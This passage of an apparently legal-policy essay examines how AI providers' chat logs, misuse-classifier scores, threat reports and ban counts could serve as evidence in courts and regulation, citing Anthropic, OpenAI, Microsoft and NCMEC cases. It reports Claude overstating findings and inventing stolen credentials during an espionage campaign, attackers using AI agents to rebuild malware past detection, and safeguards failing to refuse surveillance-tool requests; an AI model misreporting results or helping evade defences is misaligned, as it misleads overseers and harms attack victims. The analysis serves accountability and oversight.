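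In response to these problems, the committee published a proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. Under the rule, "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the requirements of Rule 702 if it would count as expert opinion coming from a witness. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association commented that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Other commenters thought there was not yet a problem to solve. According to Williams (2026), in *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the Justice Department believed that Rule 702 already covered AI-generated evidence.

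In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. It prepared a revised draft that refers to artificial intelligence instead of machines in general, which addresses the common complaint that "machine-generated" was too broad. Under this draft a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies that show a low error rate.

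The revised draft defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. A misuse classifier clearly fits this definition. The raw log of a conversation probably would not fall under the rule, even though an AI wrote half of it, because a party normally offers the chatbot's answer to show what the user received, which involves no expert opinion.

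The draft's explanatory note lists questions for judges to consider, and several would be awkward for AI providers. One is what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce the result. A provider that deletes prompts after 30 days but keeps the scores could not rerun the classifier on the original text. Another is whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether the opposing party has access to it. A provider may not want to give that access, since a fraudster who knew how the classifier worked could write prompts to evade detection.

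Federal courts will not have Rule 707 soon, if ever. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee planned to have technology experts examine the draft in the fall. Its October 15 meeting in Boston opened with a panel on deepfakes that included staff from OpenAI and Meta, Brinsa reports. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project. For now, judges have to handle classifier scores under the existing rules, and a careful lawyer would bring an expert.

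### Who was using the account

A genuine log shows what an account did, but a provider's certificate that the log is genuine cannot show who was using the account. In *United States v. Browne* (2016), a child exploitation case, prosecutors offered Facebook chats with a certificate from the company's records custodian. A federal appeals court held that the certificate was not enough, because Facebook could confirm only that messages had passed between certain accounts, and the case depended on who had written them. The court upheld the conviction because other evidence, including victims' testimony and Browne's own admissions, tied him to the account. A chatbot log would raise the same question, which would be harder to answer because there is often no human on the other end who could identify the user.

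Microsoft's case against the group it calls Storm-2139 shows that an account name can be misleading. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company discovered in late July 2024 that someone was generating prohibited images with customers' API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software. It investigated and found that the keys were stolen. The customers included companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

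Azure's monitoring resembles the systems at Anthropic and OpenAI. Microsoft also keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, unless it has approved a customer to turn abuse monitoring off. Each request includes an identifier for the customer's Azure resource. Someone who read these records without knowing that a group had stolen companies' keys could have blamed those companies.

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in the Eastern District of Virginia in December 2024. Much of the evidence about who they were came from outside the logs. Microsoft traced the group's websites and code repositories and monitored the group's communication channels. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that after the case became public, some members speculated online about who the defendants were, and suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame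 others. In February 2025 Microsoft named four people, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

The logs were probably more useful for telling the users apart. Microsoft alleged that four of the unnamed defendants had made harmful images, including non-consensual intimate images of celebrities. Three others had gained access unlawfully but did not appear to have generated anything that broke Microsoft's terms. Microsoft probably could not have made that distinction without records of what each user produced.

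The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. This was only a limited test of the evidence, because the seizure came before the court unsealed the filings and the defendants had not yet had a chance to challenge Microsoft's account. Microsoft said it was preparing criminal referrals, and it dropped its claims against a person in Illinois to avoid complicating a possible prosecution. Microsoft's page *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* lists arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt for members of two other networks, but only the court-ordered seizure for Storm-2139.

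Microsoft also had an advantage that most victims of AI misuse lack, because the injuries it mainly claimed happened on its own systems, where it keeps records. It claimed that the group broke into its computers and got around its technical protections. A celebrity who wanted damages for a fake image would have to show which user made it, that somebody published it, and what injury followed. The public filings would not help much, because Microsoft left out the celebrities' names, the prompts and the images to avoid spreading the material.

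A prosecutor with a warrant may be able to obtain a user's conversations, but the provider's conclusions about them are harder to use at trial because the Constitution gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a forensic expert could not pass on an absent analyst's statements to the jury, even as the basis for the expert's own opinion. If a provider's investigator wrote a report for the prosecution that attributed an account to the defendant, the prosecutor would very likely have to call that investigator to testify. The raw log is easier to admit because a machine recorded it, so no absent person is making an accusation.

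### When the log is evidence against the provider

Plaintiffs can also use monitoring data as evidence against the company that collected it. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, the plaintiffs rely on OpenAI's flagging data in their complaint. Such data could also be relevant to the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, because OpenAI had banned the attacker's account before the attack.

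In a case like *Raine*, a classifier score that is too unreliable to prove what a user intended may still help to prove what the provider knew. A plaintiff who offers the score as evidence that the provider had a warning need only show that the system produced it and that the provider could have acted on it, not that the score was right.

How much a classifier's flag proves about what the provider knew depends on what happened next. If no employee opened the conversation, the provider can argue that an automated score did not give it knowledge of the contents, particularly when its classifiers flag thousands of harmless conversations a day. The plaintiff can answer that negligence also covers what a reasonable company should have known, and that this company built the classifier to find such conversations. A reviewer's note is stronger evidence, because a person read the text and reached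 a view. A ban is also strong evidence if the provider recorded a reason that suggests it saw some danger, such as the user describing violence, rather than a reason like logging in from an unsupported country.

A provider's knowledge is evidence of fault because it helps show whether the harm was foreseeable and whether the provider responded reasonably. It does not establish that the provider caused the harm. A company can know a great deal about a dangerous user without having influenced what the user did, and it can also cause an injury it had no warning of.

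After an attack like the one in Tumbler Ridge, a plaintiff could make either of two arguments about cause, each requiring different evidence. The first is that the chatbot's answers helped or encouraged the attacker. This requires the text of the answers and some sign that the attacker acted on them. An earlier ban is weak evidence for this argument and might even help the provider, since it cut off that account before the attack. The second is that the company should have warned the police. The chatbot's answers hardly matter to this argument. The plaintiff has to show that the company had a duty to report the user, that the police would have acted on the report and that their action would have prevented the attack. Most of that evidence would come from the police.

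In a suicide case, the log can be more direct evidence of the harm, because the user may have described their state of mind to the model day by day. The log may contain both advice to get help and answers that made things worse, and each side will emphasize the part that supports its case. The plaintiff can use the timing of the flags to show when the company could have stepped in. Showing whether the person would have lived if the company had done so, or if the model had answered differently, requires medical and family evidence that no provider holds.

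### Fiction, missing messages and events outside the chat

Even a complete log from a known user can mislead a reader about the user's intent. A novelist may ask for a convincing letter from a fraudster, and a company's security team may ask for fake bank emails to train its staff. Users can also invent such a purpose to get an answer. The text is the same in each case, so a lawyer has to look for other signs of intent in the account. For example, if the user goes on to ask which customers of a particular bank are over 70, and then pastes in a list of addresses, fiction is an unlikely explanation.

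Gaps in the log create a similar risk. The provider may have deleted earlier conversations, or the user may have moved between several accounts or several companies' models. Monitoring systems can make the gaps worse if they preserve only the messages that a classifier flagged, such as a violent paragraph without the 50 pages of a crime story that would explain it. If one side offers only part of a conversation, Rule 106 lets the other side insist on any other part that the jury ought in fairness to consider at the same time, but this helps only if that part was saved.

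Proving harm outside the platform is the most serious difficulty for a plaintiff, but other records can sometimes supply the missing evidence. Suppose the chatbot drafted the bank email at 10:02, with an odd phrase in its second sentence. The victim's mail provider has a message containing the same phrase, sent at 10:40 from an internet address that the account holder also used to log in to the chatbot. The victim's bank has a record of a transfer at 11:15. Together these records could persuade a jury that the user sent the chatbot's text and that the victim lost money because of it. That may be enough if the defendant is the sender. If the victim is suing the AI provider, the provider can still argue that the user would have written a good enough email without help.

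## Published threat reports as case evidence

Few people outside an AI company see its account logs, so a regulator, journalist or victim usually has to start from a threat report. By then, the provider has already chosen the case, interpreted the log and left out most of it.

Threat reports deserve the same scrutiny as medical case reports, which are a similar kind of evidence. A case report describes one unusual patient in detail. It can show that a drug may cause a certain reaction, but not how often. A careful reader first asks whether the patient really took the drug and whether something else could explain the symptoms. It also helps if a second doctor has examined the patient.

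### The dispute over GTG-1002

The best-known of these reports is Anthropic's November 2025 account of an espionage campaign it had detected that September. Anthropic calls the attackers GTG-1002, where GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group," its label for people it catches abusing AI. They targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of break-ins. News coverage sometimes confused targets with victims. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opened by saying that Anthropic claimed at least 30 breaches.

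Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the operation's tactical work by itself. It inferred this from the pace, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. At the peak, Claude handled several operations per second, which no human could match. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

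The percentage describes how the attackers divided the work once an operation was running. It leaves out their preparation and does not measure how much of the damage they could have done without AI. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the hardest part was building the framework that directed Claude, which people did. He thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI. His estimate is more useful for the fifth step of proof, the difference the AI made, but the article gives no basis for it.

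According to Anthropic, Claude also frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data, for example by reporting stolen credentials that did not work. A model's message in an agent's log reporting a successful theft may therefore be false, so an investigator needs the response from the victim's system, or the victim's own records, to confirm it.

Security researchers objected that they could check almost none of the claims in Anthropic's report. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that it had no indicators of compromise and that existing tools could already detect the techniques it described. The technology news site The Stack collected similar reactions, including one from a specialist who writes as "djnn" and said the report lacked the usual contents of a threat report, such as file fingerprints, the attackers' addresses and the names of their tools. Jen Easterly,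 a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but pointed out that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had sped up or how often humans had to intervene.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. That may well be the right choice for security, since publishing an attacker's server addresses alerts the attacker, who can then switch servers. Private sharing can protect the next target, but courts and journalists can't check the indicators unless a recipient comes forward.

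Published indicators would have answered only part of the criticism. A bank that found one of the attackers' addresses in its network records would know that they had reached its systems, but not whether a model or a person had issued the commands. The Stack contrasts Anthropic's report with one that the security firm Volexity had published a month earlier about another group with suspected links to China. Volexity included indicators, but it had to infer the use of AI from nonsensical decisions, the tempo of the campaign and the wide variety of the attacks, and it warned that no single data point could prove it. Anthropic could see the use of AI but only part of the attacks. Google can sometimes see both the AI use and the attacks, through Gemini and Mandiant.

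### Confidence in attribution

Anthropic had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was behind GTG-1002. Klein gave CyberScoop some of the reasons but said he could not disclose everything. The group's infrastructure and behavior overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday.

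Office hours are weak evidence by themselves, because they fit any office in the same time zone. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, would have expected Chinese state hackers to use a private model instead of a closely watched American one, and speculated that they wanted people to notice. "High confidence" is a term from intelligence work that describes the quality of the evidence behind a judgment, and it does not correspond to any legal standard of proof.

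In its September 2026 report, Anthropic attributes some cases more confidently than others. It assessed "with high confidence" that two surveillance teams were associated with Iranian paramilitary security bodies. In another case, someone in China used Claude to draft specifications for an anti-torpedo weapon, but Anthropic could not attribute the work to a specific entity. Its best-supported attribution may be of a Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic, because the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner supplied the original tip and independently confirmed who was involved.

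How much attribution matters depends on the defendant. A prosecutor charging the hackers has to prove who they were, but a victim suing the AI provider mainly has to prove what the account did, what the provider knew and what happened to the victim. The victim often doesn't need to prove which ministry employed the hackers.

### What changed in the September 2026 report

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training one model on another model's answers). The cases are not typical, so readers cannot use them to estimate how common any kind of misuse is. Anthropic's separate study of 832 banned accounts is a better starting point for such estimates.

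Outsiders can check more of this report than of the one on GTG-1002. For the network of fake dating apps, Anthropic listed web domains, a server address and app package names. It also gave technical traces or the names of the attackers' malware for several of the hacking cases. A company that suspects it was a victim can search its records for these, and a match would help with the third step of proof, use in the world.

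The report also defines uplift as the boost in capability that AI provides, "or how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI," and Anthropic assesses it by looking at speed, scale and depth. The second half of the definition is close to what a court would want to know about the AI's contribution. But a group can become much more capable without injuring anyone, so a boost in capability isn't proof of harm. Anthropic's statements about uplift are also expert judgments rather than measurements, because no log records what would have happened without AI.

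### Two cases, step by step

Two cases from the report show how much this kind of evidence can establish. GTG-20006, an espionage group, used Claude to run phishing campaigns, break into networks and maintain its malware. GTG-87001, a group of engineers in northern Yemen, used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles.

| Step | GTG-20006 | Yemen weapons group |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Strong: instructions for each stage of the operation | Strong: requests for guidance software across many sessions |
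| Model's answer | Strong: Claude ran commands on victims' systems and rewrote malware | Fairly strong: Claude wrote and reviewed code, though safeguards blocked many requests |
| Use in the world | Strong: live attacks, some of which outside firms also saw | Moderate: one field test |
| Injury | Fairly strong: detailed thefts from unnamed organizations | None reported |
| Difference the AI made | Moderate for speed, weak for any particular theft | Weak: saved labor, but no working weapon |

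Anthropic reports that the group GTG-20006 copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and stole the development kit for a drone's vision system. The group also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa, along with registry data on over half a million companies. It took mail records from at least eight organizations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. Anthropic does not name the victims, so readers cannot check the account with them. A court or a regulator with the right powers could order Anthropic to identify them.

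Other companies saw part of the same activity. GTG-20006 compromised at least three firms that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and redirected guests to servers that delivered malware. *Hackers Hijack Hotel Wi-Fi to Steal Microsoft 365 Credentials* (Paganini, 2026) describes findings that the security firm ReliaQuest had already published on hijacked Wi-Fi at hotels and conference centers. Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026) later provided a table of indicators and attributed the activity to a branch of Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments identify as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic links its case to Microsoft's report and describes its own attribution as consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard. Similar malware names lend the link some support, since Anthropic's list of the group's malware includes "CloudSyncSvc" and Microsoft describes a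 malicious program that used the name "Cloud Sync Service."

Microsoft's report is a second account of the attacks, but not a fully independent one, since Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with the investigation. Microsoft reports that AI supported "a significant portion" of the operations, but it does not name a model. It also suspects that AI helped write one piece of malware because the code had unusually full comments and a consistent style, though these features are only a clue. The report is therefore good evidence of the attacks but much weaker evidence of Claude's part in them.

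Some of the thefts would probably have happened without Claude. Microsoft traces Midnight Blizzard's use of the same sign-in trick back to August 2024 and does not consider it fundamentally new. Claude mostly added speed. The group's AI agents watched for signs that security products had detected its malware, then rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. Anthropic concludes that, "at least in theory," capable attackers can now get around new defenses faster than defenders can create them. A drone maker that wanted to blame Claude for its loss would need more specific evidence, such as proof that its security software had blocked one version of the malware and missed the version Claude rebuilt. The provider's log might show when Claude rebuilt the malware, and the drone maker's own records might show when that version got in.

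Whether data theft counts as a legal injury depends on the victim. A company that loses an unannounced product design has plainly lost something valuable. The people in the 300,000 identity records have a harder case, because US federal courts disagree about when people can sue over stolen data that nobody has yet misused.

The Yemen case has a more alarming subject but is weaker evidence of harm. The group was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometers, and another family of missiles. It used Claude in place of human software engineers and gave separate copies of the model different jobs, such as writing and reviewing code. The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group's engineers asked Claude why.

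The group's questions are fairly good evidence that the test took place, since people rarely ask for help with an invented failure. But Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon, and its published account does not explain the failure. The account reports no injury, so nobody could sue for damages on these facts. Prosecutors might still use the case, because attempts and conspiracies can be crimes even if they fail. A regulator could also cite it as evidence that people try to use these models for weapons, which is relevant to whether harm is foreseeable.

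### OpenAI's reports and the reach of propaganda

OpenAI has generally made more modest claims about what AI adds. Its October 2025 report described hackers who followed well-known methods and used its models mostly to work faster. Its malware examples included what OpenAI called basic prototypes of low to middling maturity.

OpenAI's February 2026 report is strongest on the third step of proof. Propaganda is public, so investigators can search the internet for the text ChatGPT produced. In one operation, a Russian-linked user generated an article that later appeared on a Ghanaian news website. Somebody had deleted the long dashes from ChatGPT's draft, apparently to hide its origin, which left the text garbled. That flaw is hard to explain unless the article came from the draft. Private messages are much harder to trace. When a fake consulting firm had ChatGPT draft emails inviting US officials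 and policy analysts to paid consultations, OpenAI could not determine whether anyone had sent them.

OpenAI and Anthropic rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution published. It runs from Category One, for content that stays within one community on one platform, to Category Six. Anthropic put a network of about 70 fake news sites, with at least 8,913 articles, in Category Two because it found no sign that the articles had spread beyond the network's own websites and social media accounts. OpenAI put two operations at the low end of Category Four because regional news sites in Argentina and several African countries had carried their articles, although typical Facebook posts in the Argentine case drew fewer than ten reactions. The rating depends on how far the content spread and does not show whether anyone believed it or was injured by it.

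One example in the OpenAI report comes close to an experiment. A user linked to the Russian "Rybar" network asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found that different accounts had posted six of them. One posted by an account with over 600,000 followers got more than 150,000 views, while another posted by an account with 827 followers got 57. OpenAI concluded that the size of the audience probably mattered more than the use of AI. That seems right about reach, although six tweets with different wording are a small sample. The comparison cannot show how much time or money the user saved by having ChatGPT write the tweets.

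OpenAI's newest report, *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 8, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It covers a Russian operation in Latin America and an Iranian one that planted articles under invented journalists' names. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category Five, the highest rating of any operation it has stopped. Yet in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators using its models to write campaign material. They mainly used the models to write reports to a superior. People produced much of the Russian operation's output. According to Antoniuk, local employees of a fake research center did much of the center's published research, apparently without knowing that they worked for Russians.

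Those employees could also be useful witnesses, because they can describe who hired them and what they were told to do. In an earlier case, in August 2026, OpenAI banned Russian accounts that promoted a think tank. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that researchers said the think tank had falsely claimed them as affiliates. Those researchers could also be witnesses, because they can confirm from their own knowledge, without relying on OpenAI's logs, that the claim was false.

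### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to play down

Providers can gain from making misuse look serious. The Stack reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that regulators would eliminate open models. LeCun had an interest too, because Meta had released its own open-weight models. But Anthropic does end its report on GTG-1002 with a case for its own product, arguing that the abilities that help attackers also make Claude crucial for defense and encouraging security teams to experiment with AI.

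The choice of which cases to publish can also serve a company's interests. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese competitors of copying its models through distillation, so it is both investigator and injured party. It uses the report's biological cases to argue for verifying customers and retaining data.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) raises the same concern. One of the two operations it describes spread complaints that data centers, which OpenAI needs, were raising electricity bills. The other was linked to accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI's models had apparently generated none of those claims, so OpenAI connected the accounts through their public behavior rather than its logs. OpenAI rated the activity Category One, the lowest level, which counts against the suspicion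 that it was exaggerating.

Lawsuits and worried customers give providers a reason to play down misuse. Anthropic's use of the word "disrupted" is an example. In the weapons cases, it means that Anthropic banned every account it could link to the group, and Anthropic describes those bans as having shut down the whole operation. Yet the Yemen group had already built simulation tools that work without Claude. In Mali, a user had Claude help build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The ban stopped the user's development work with Claude but not the system, which runs on local models.

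Given these motives, it is reasonable to give more weight to statements against the company's interest. Anthropic had little to gain from revealing that its safeguards missed many harmful requests or that Claude invented results. Its claim that GTG-1002 was the first attack of its kind deserves more caution, as does OpenAI's view that its models mainly add speed, which would help OpenAI in court. Still, the two companies' findings are more similar than their tone suggests. In September 2026, Anthropic also found that none of the hacking operations depended on an entirely new technique. It thought AI had changed the cost of the labor, which is a more consequential kind of speed than OpenAI described a year earlier.

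### Using a report in court

A threat report can justify opening an investigation, which requires only suspicion. It can also be good evidence against the company that wrote it, since Rule 801(d)(2) covers published statements as well as internal notes. Anthropic wrote that its safeguards "did not refuse many of the surveillance software tooling requests" from the Iranian teams. It also reported that Claude, posing as invented partners on the dating apps, talked to at least 25,000 people within two weeks and stayed in character in some exchanges where users disclosed serious illness or acute distress. Someone who lost money on those apps could quote both statements about them in a lawsuit against Anthropic. Publishing a report like this also makes it harder for a provider to argue that it could not have foreseen similar misuse.

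Rule 407 gives the provider some protection, because a plaintiff generally cannot use improvements a company made after an injury to prove that the company was negligent. The rule would probably exclude many of the reports' passages about strengthened safeguards, at least as proof of fault. Courts have often treated a company's analysis of what went wrong differently from the repair, so a report's description of the failure may still be admitted.

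A provider has more trouble using its own report as a defense. Rule 801(d)(2) lets a party use only its opponent's statements, so OpenAI could not simply file its October 2025 report to prove that its models gave hackers no new abilities. It would need a witness the plaintiff's lawyer could question.

A threat report is hearsay when offered against anyone else, such as the hackers, to prove what they did, and it may contain several layers of hearsay. For example, Anthropic reports that a team of Russian drone developers claimed to have funding from the Ministry of Defence, which Anthropic could not verify. A party who wanted to prove the funding this way would need one hearsay exception for Anthropic's statement and another for the developers'. The business records exception is a poor fit because Anthropic writes these reports for the public, not as routine records of its work. The exception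 in Rule 803(8) lets parties in civil cases use factual findings from official investigations, but it covers only public agencies.

An expert witness may get around part of the problem, because Rule 703 lets experts rely on inadmissible material if others in their field would reasonably rely on it too. A security analyst could consult Anthropic's report when forming an opinion about an attack, but usually could not read it to the jury as proof of what happened.

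Suppose one of the drone-component makers sued the people who copied its mailboxes. The report could help the company's lawyers discover that it was a victim and work out which records to demand, though the jury might never see the report. At trial, the lawyers would want the certified account log, an Anthropic investigator to explain what connects the account to the defendants, and the company's record of the mailbox export. A Microsoft analyst might link the servers involved to the same group.

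## Counts of banned accounts and the problem of selection

A regulator writing a rule about AI misuse needs more than one well-documented case. The benzene ruling suggests that an agency may have to estimate how large a risk is. Providers' ban totals are an obvious place to start, but they depend both on how many people misuse the model and on how many of them the provider catches. Anthropic's total rose almost eightfold from one half-year to the next, and more abuse, more customers, a stricter rule or a better classifier could each have caused that rise.

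Selection bias makes these totals even harder to interpret. It arises when recorded cases differ systematically from unrecorded ones, for example because a provider catches clumsy fraudsters more often than careful ones. The records then give a wrong picture of both how many fraudsters there are and what they are like. Collecting more records in the same way does not correct the error.

### Anthropic's study of 832 accounts

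Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The company's automated safeguards and investigators had found the accounts. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), these were the subset of accounts banned for cyber misuse that had enough detail for a thorough assessment of the attackers' techniques.

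The team identified the techniques in its summary of each account and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of hacking methods. This produced 13,873 observed actions. That is about 17 per account, close to the 16 distinct techniques that the median account used, so each "action" seems to be a technique that appeared in an account's summary, however often the user tried it, rather than a separate attack.

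The results are informative about these accounts. Users of 560 accounts had Claude help with malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, or moving through a network after breaking into it. About 80 percent used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of three components: how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed to the harm the user asked for, and the observed or potential impact. Its inputs include Anthropic's own safety classifiers and threat intelligence from inside and outside the company. The team added the components because multiplying them would give a score of zero to someone who built working malware but had no known victim. This is sensible for defenders who must decide which cases to look at first, but it also means that an account can score high without having injured anyone.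 Guru and colleagues also caution that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to a change in what attackers do, but they accept that better detection may have contributed.

### How better detection can look like a growing threat

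Better detection could in principle explain the whole rise. For example, 1,000 attackers might use a model in each half of the year, with 330 of them higher-risk both times. In the first half, the provider might catch and document 10 percent of attackers, regardless of risk. In the second half, it might still document 10 percent of the lower-risk attackers but 26 percent of the higher-risk ones.

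| | Higher-risk | Lower-risk | Higher-risk share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers in each half-year | 330 | 670 | 33% |
| Recorded in the first half | 33 | 67 | 33% |
| Recorded in the second half | 86 | 67 | 56% |

The recorded share of higher-risk accounts has risen from 33 to 56 percent, although the attackers have not changed. The odds that a recorded account is higher-risk rose from 33:67 in the first half to 56:44 in the second, a factor of about 2.6 (about 2.5 with the unrounded shares, 33.5 and 56.1 percent). If higher-risk attackers became 2.6 times as likely as others to enter the sample, that would explain the rise even if their true share stayed the same.

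Selection could account for nearly all of the factor of 2.6. An account entered the study only if Anthropic caught it and the log contained enough detail. If higher-risk attackers became 1.6 times as likely as others to pass each of these two filters, the combined factor would be almost 2.6. The second filter may well favor them, because someone who has an agent run commands inside a victim's network leaves a fuller log than someone who only asks for a piece of code.

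Higher-risk attackers' greater likelihood of entering the records affects the trend only if it grew during the year, because a constant bias would distort both halves equally. Suppose they had been twice as likely as others to enter the records from the start. Their true share in the first half would then have been about 20 percent, not 33, but their likelihood of detection relative to others would still have had to grow by a further factor of 2.6 to produce the rise.

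The score could also have drifted. If Anthropic's classifiers became more sensitive over the year, the same behavior might have earned a higher score in February than in the previous April. To check whether their results depended on the part of the score that measures technical skill, Guru and colleagues removed it and found that the ranking of accounts barely changed. This does not establish that the scale stayed the same from one half-year to the next, because a ranking only compares accounts with one another.

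The study also found that attackers' use of Claude to look up accounts inside a network rose by 8.9 percent and its use for automated data theft by 6.2 percent, while phishing fell by 8.6 percent. These changes could reflect attackers giving the model more of the later stages of a break-in, Anthropic becoming better at noticing those stages, or both. Some of the rise is probably real, since coding agents improved a good deal over the year, but data from these 832 accounts cannot show how much.

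The next comparison may be harder to interpret because Anthropic has used the findings to expand its classifiers to catch techniques associated with high scores. This is a good use of the research, but it will tend to put more high-scoring accounts in any later sample even if attackers do not change their behavior. A regulator comparing two years of such data would need a record of when and how the detection system changed.

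A regulator can still use the study to show that a kind of misuse exists. If the classifications are right, at least 560 accounts used Claude to work on malware, and undetected cases can only raise that number. The FTC could cite this minimum as part of its evidence of a widespread pattern, but it could not use the study to establish what proportion of attackers are dangerous or how fast that proportion is growing.

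### The cases that no count includes

Anthropic's records leave out people who used another company's model, people who run open-weight models on their own machines, and Claude users whom its systems never flagged. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* gives three reasons attackers might move to open-weight models: they may become about as cost-effective as commercial ones, the safeguards on commercial models may become too restrictive, or an attack may not need the best model available. If stricter safeguards drive attackers away, a provider's ban count could fall while the number of attacks stays the same.

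Counts of banned accounts do not reliably show how many people misused the models, partly because each provider may see only some of an attacker's activity. Lawfare describes a hacker who used both Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. Outside researchers at OALABS learned this from a copy of his working files, not from either provider. Adding the two providers' totals would have counted him twice if both had banned him, and missed him if each had seen only a harmless-looking part of his work. Someone who opens a new account after every ban would also be counted more than once in a single provider's total.

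The direction in which these omissions together bias the results is hard to determine. A provider may overlook minor offenders because they do little to attract attention, which would make the typical misuser look more dangerous than he is. It may also overlook the most skilled attackers because they hide well, which would have the opposite effect. Both errors can affect the same dataset, and they might not cancel out.

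### A million reports about training data

The figures on AI and child sexual exploitation show how badly a count can mislead when outsiders don't know what produced it. US companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material to NCMEC's CyberTipline when they become aware of it. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* puts the number of reports linked to generative AI at 4,700 in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

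About 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon AI Services. Before using data from the public web to train models, Amazon scanned it by comparing images with the digital fingerprints of known abuse material. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), a company spokesperson said that none of the reports concerned AI-generated material. Amazon had set the scanner to flag too much rather than risk missing anything.

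In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley that April, Amazon (2026) said its staff had later reviewed the 1,098,047 matches and confirmed 4,376 as abuse material. The other 99.6 percent were false positives, and Amazon retracted 1,093,671 reports.

Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that the reporting form had a single box labeled "Generative AI." One company might tick it for an image made by a model, another for a user's written request, and Amazon ticked it for old photographs in training data. This led to a misunderstanding in July 2025, when the New York Times wrote that there had been 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Amazon had sent 380,000 of them. The press release for a Senate bill cited the article, and about six months passed before Bloomberg's reporters established what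 the reports contained.

Under *Turner*, a legislature that restricts speech needs evidence of a real harm that the law would reduce. If lawmakers had restricted image generators based on the 2025 surge, a challenger could have pointed out that most of the surge did not involve generated images.

The problem is substantial even without Amazon's reports. The categories that NCMEC lists for the rest add up to about 330,000 reports, roughly five times the total for 2024. More than 182,000 of them involved offenders who possessed AI-generated abuse material, or made or tried to make it, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Another 133,000 contained too little information for NCMEC to tell what role AI had played.

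The same reporting form that exaggerated the number of AI cases also led to an undercount of AI-generated files. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff labeled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted them had marked only about 11,000 that way.

Changes in reporting law can also change the number of reports without a proportional change in harm. After Congress required online platforms to report child sex trafficking, their reports rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) attributes the increase to the new duty and considers the later figure more realistic.

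The most useful number for proving realized harm is NCMEC's much smaller count of more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated abuse material. Some of these people could testify or sue, whereas a report of suspicious activity may involve no identifiable victim. The true number of victims is surely higher, but many reports are of little help in finding them. More than half of the reports from several companies, including Character Technologies and X.AI, did not contain enough information to establish where the offense took place.

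### Public databases of AI incidents

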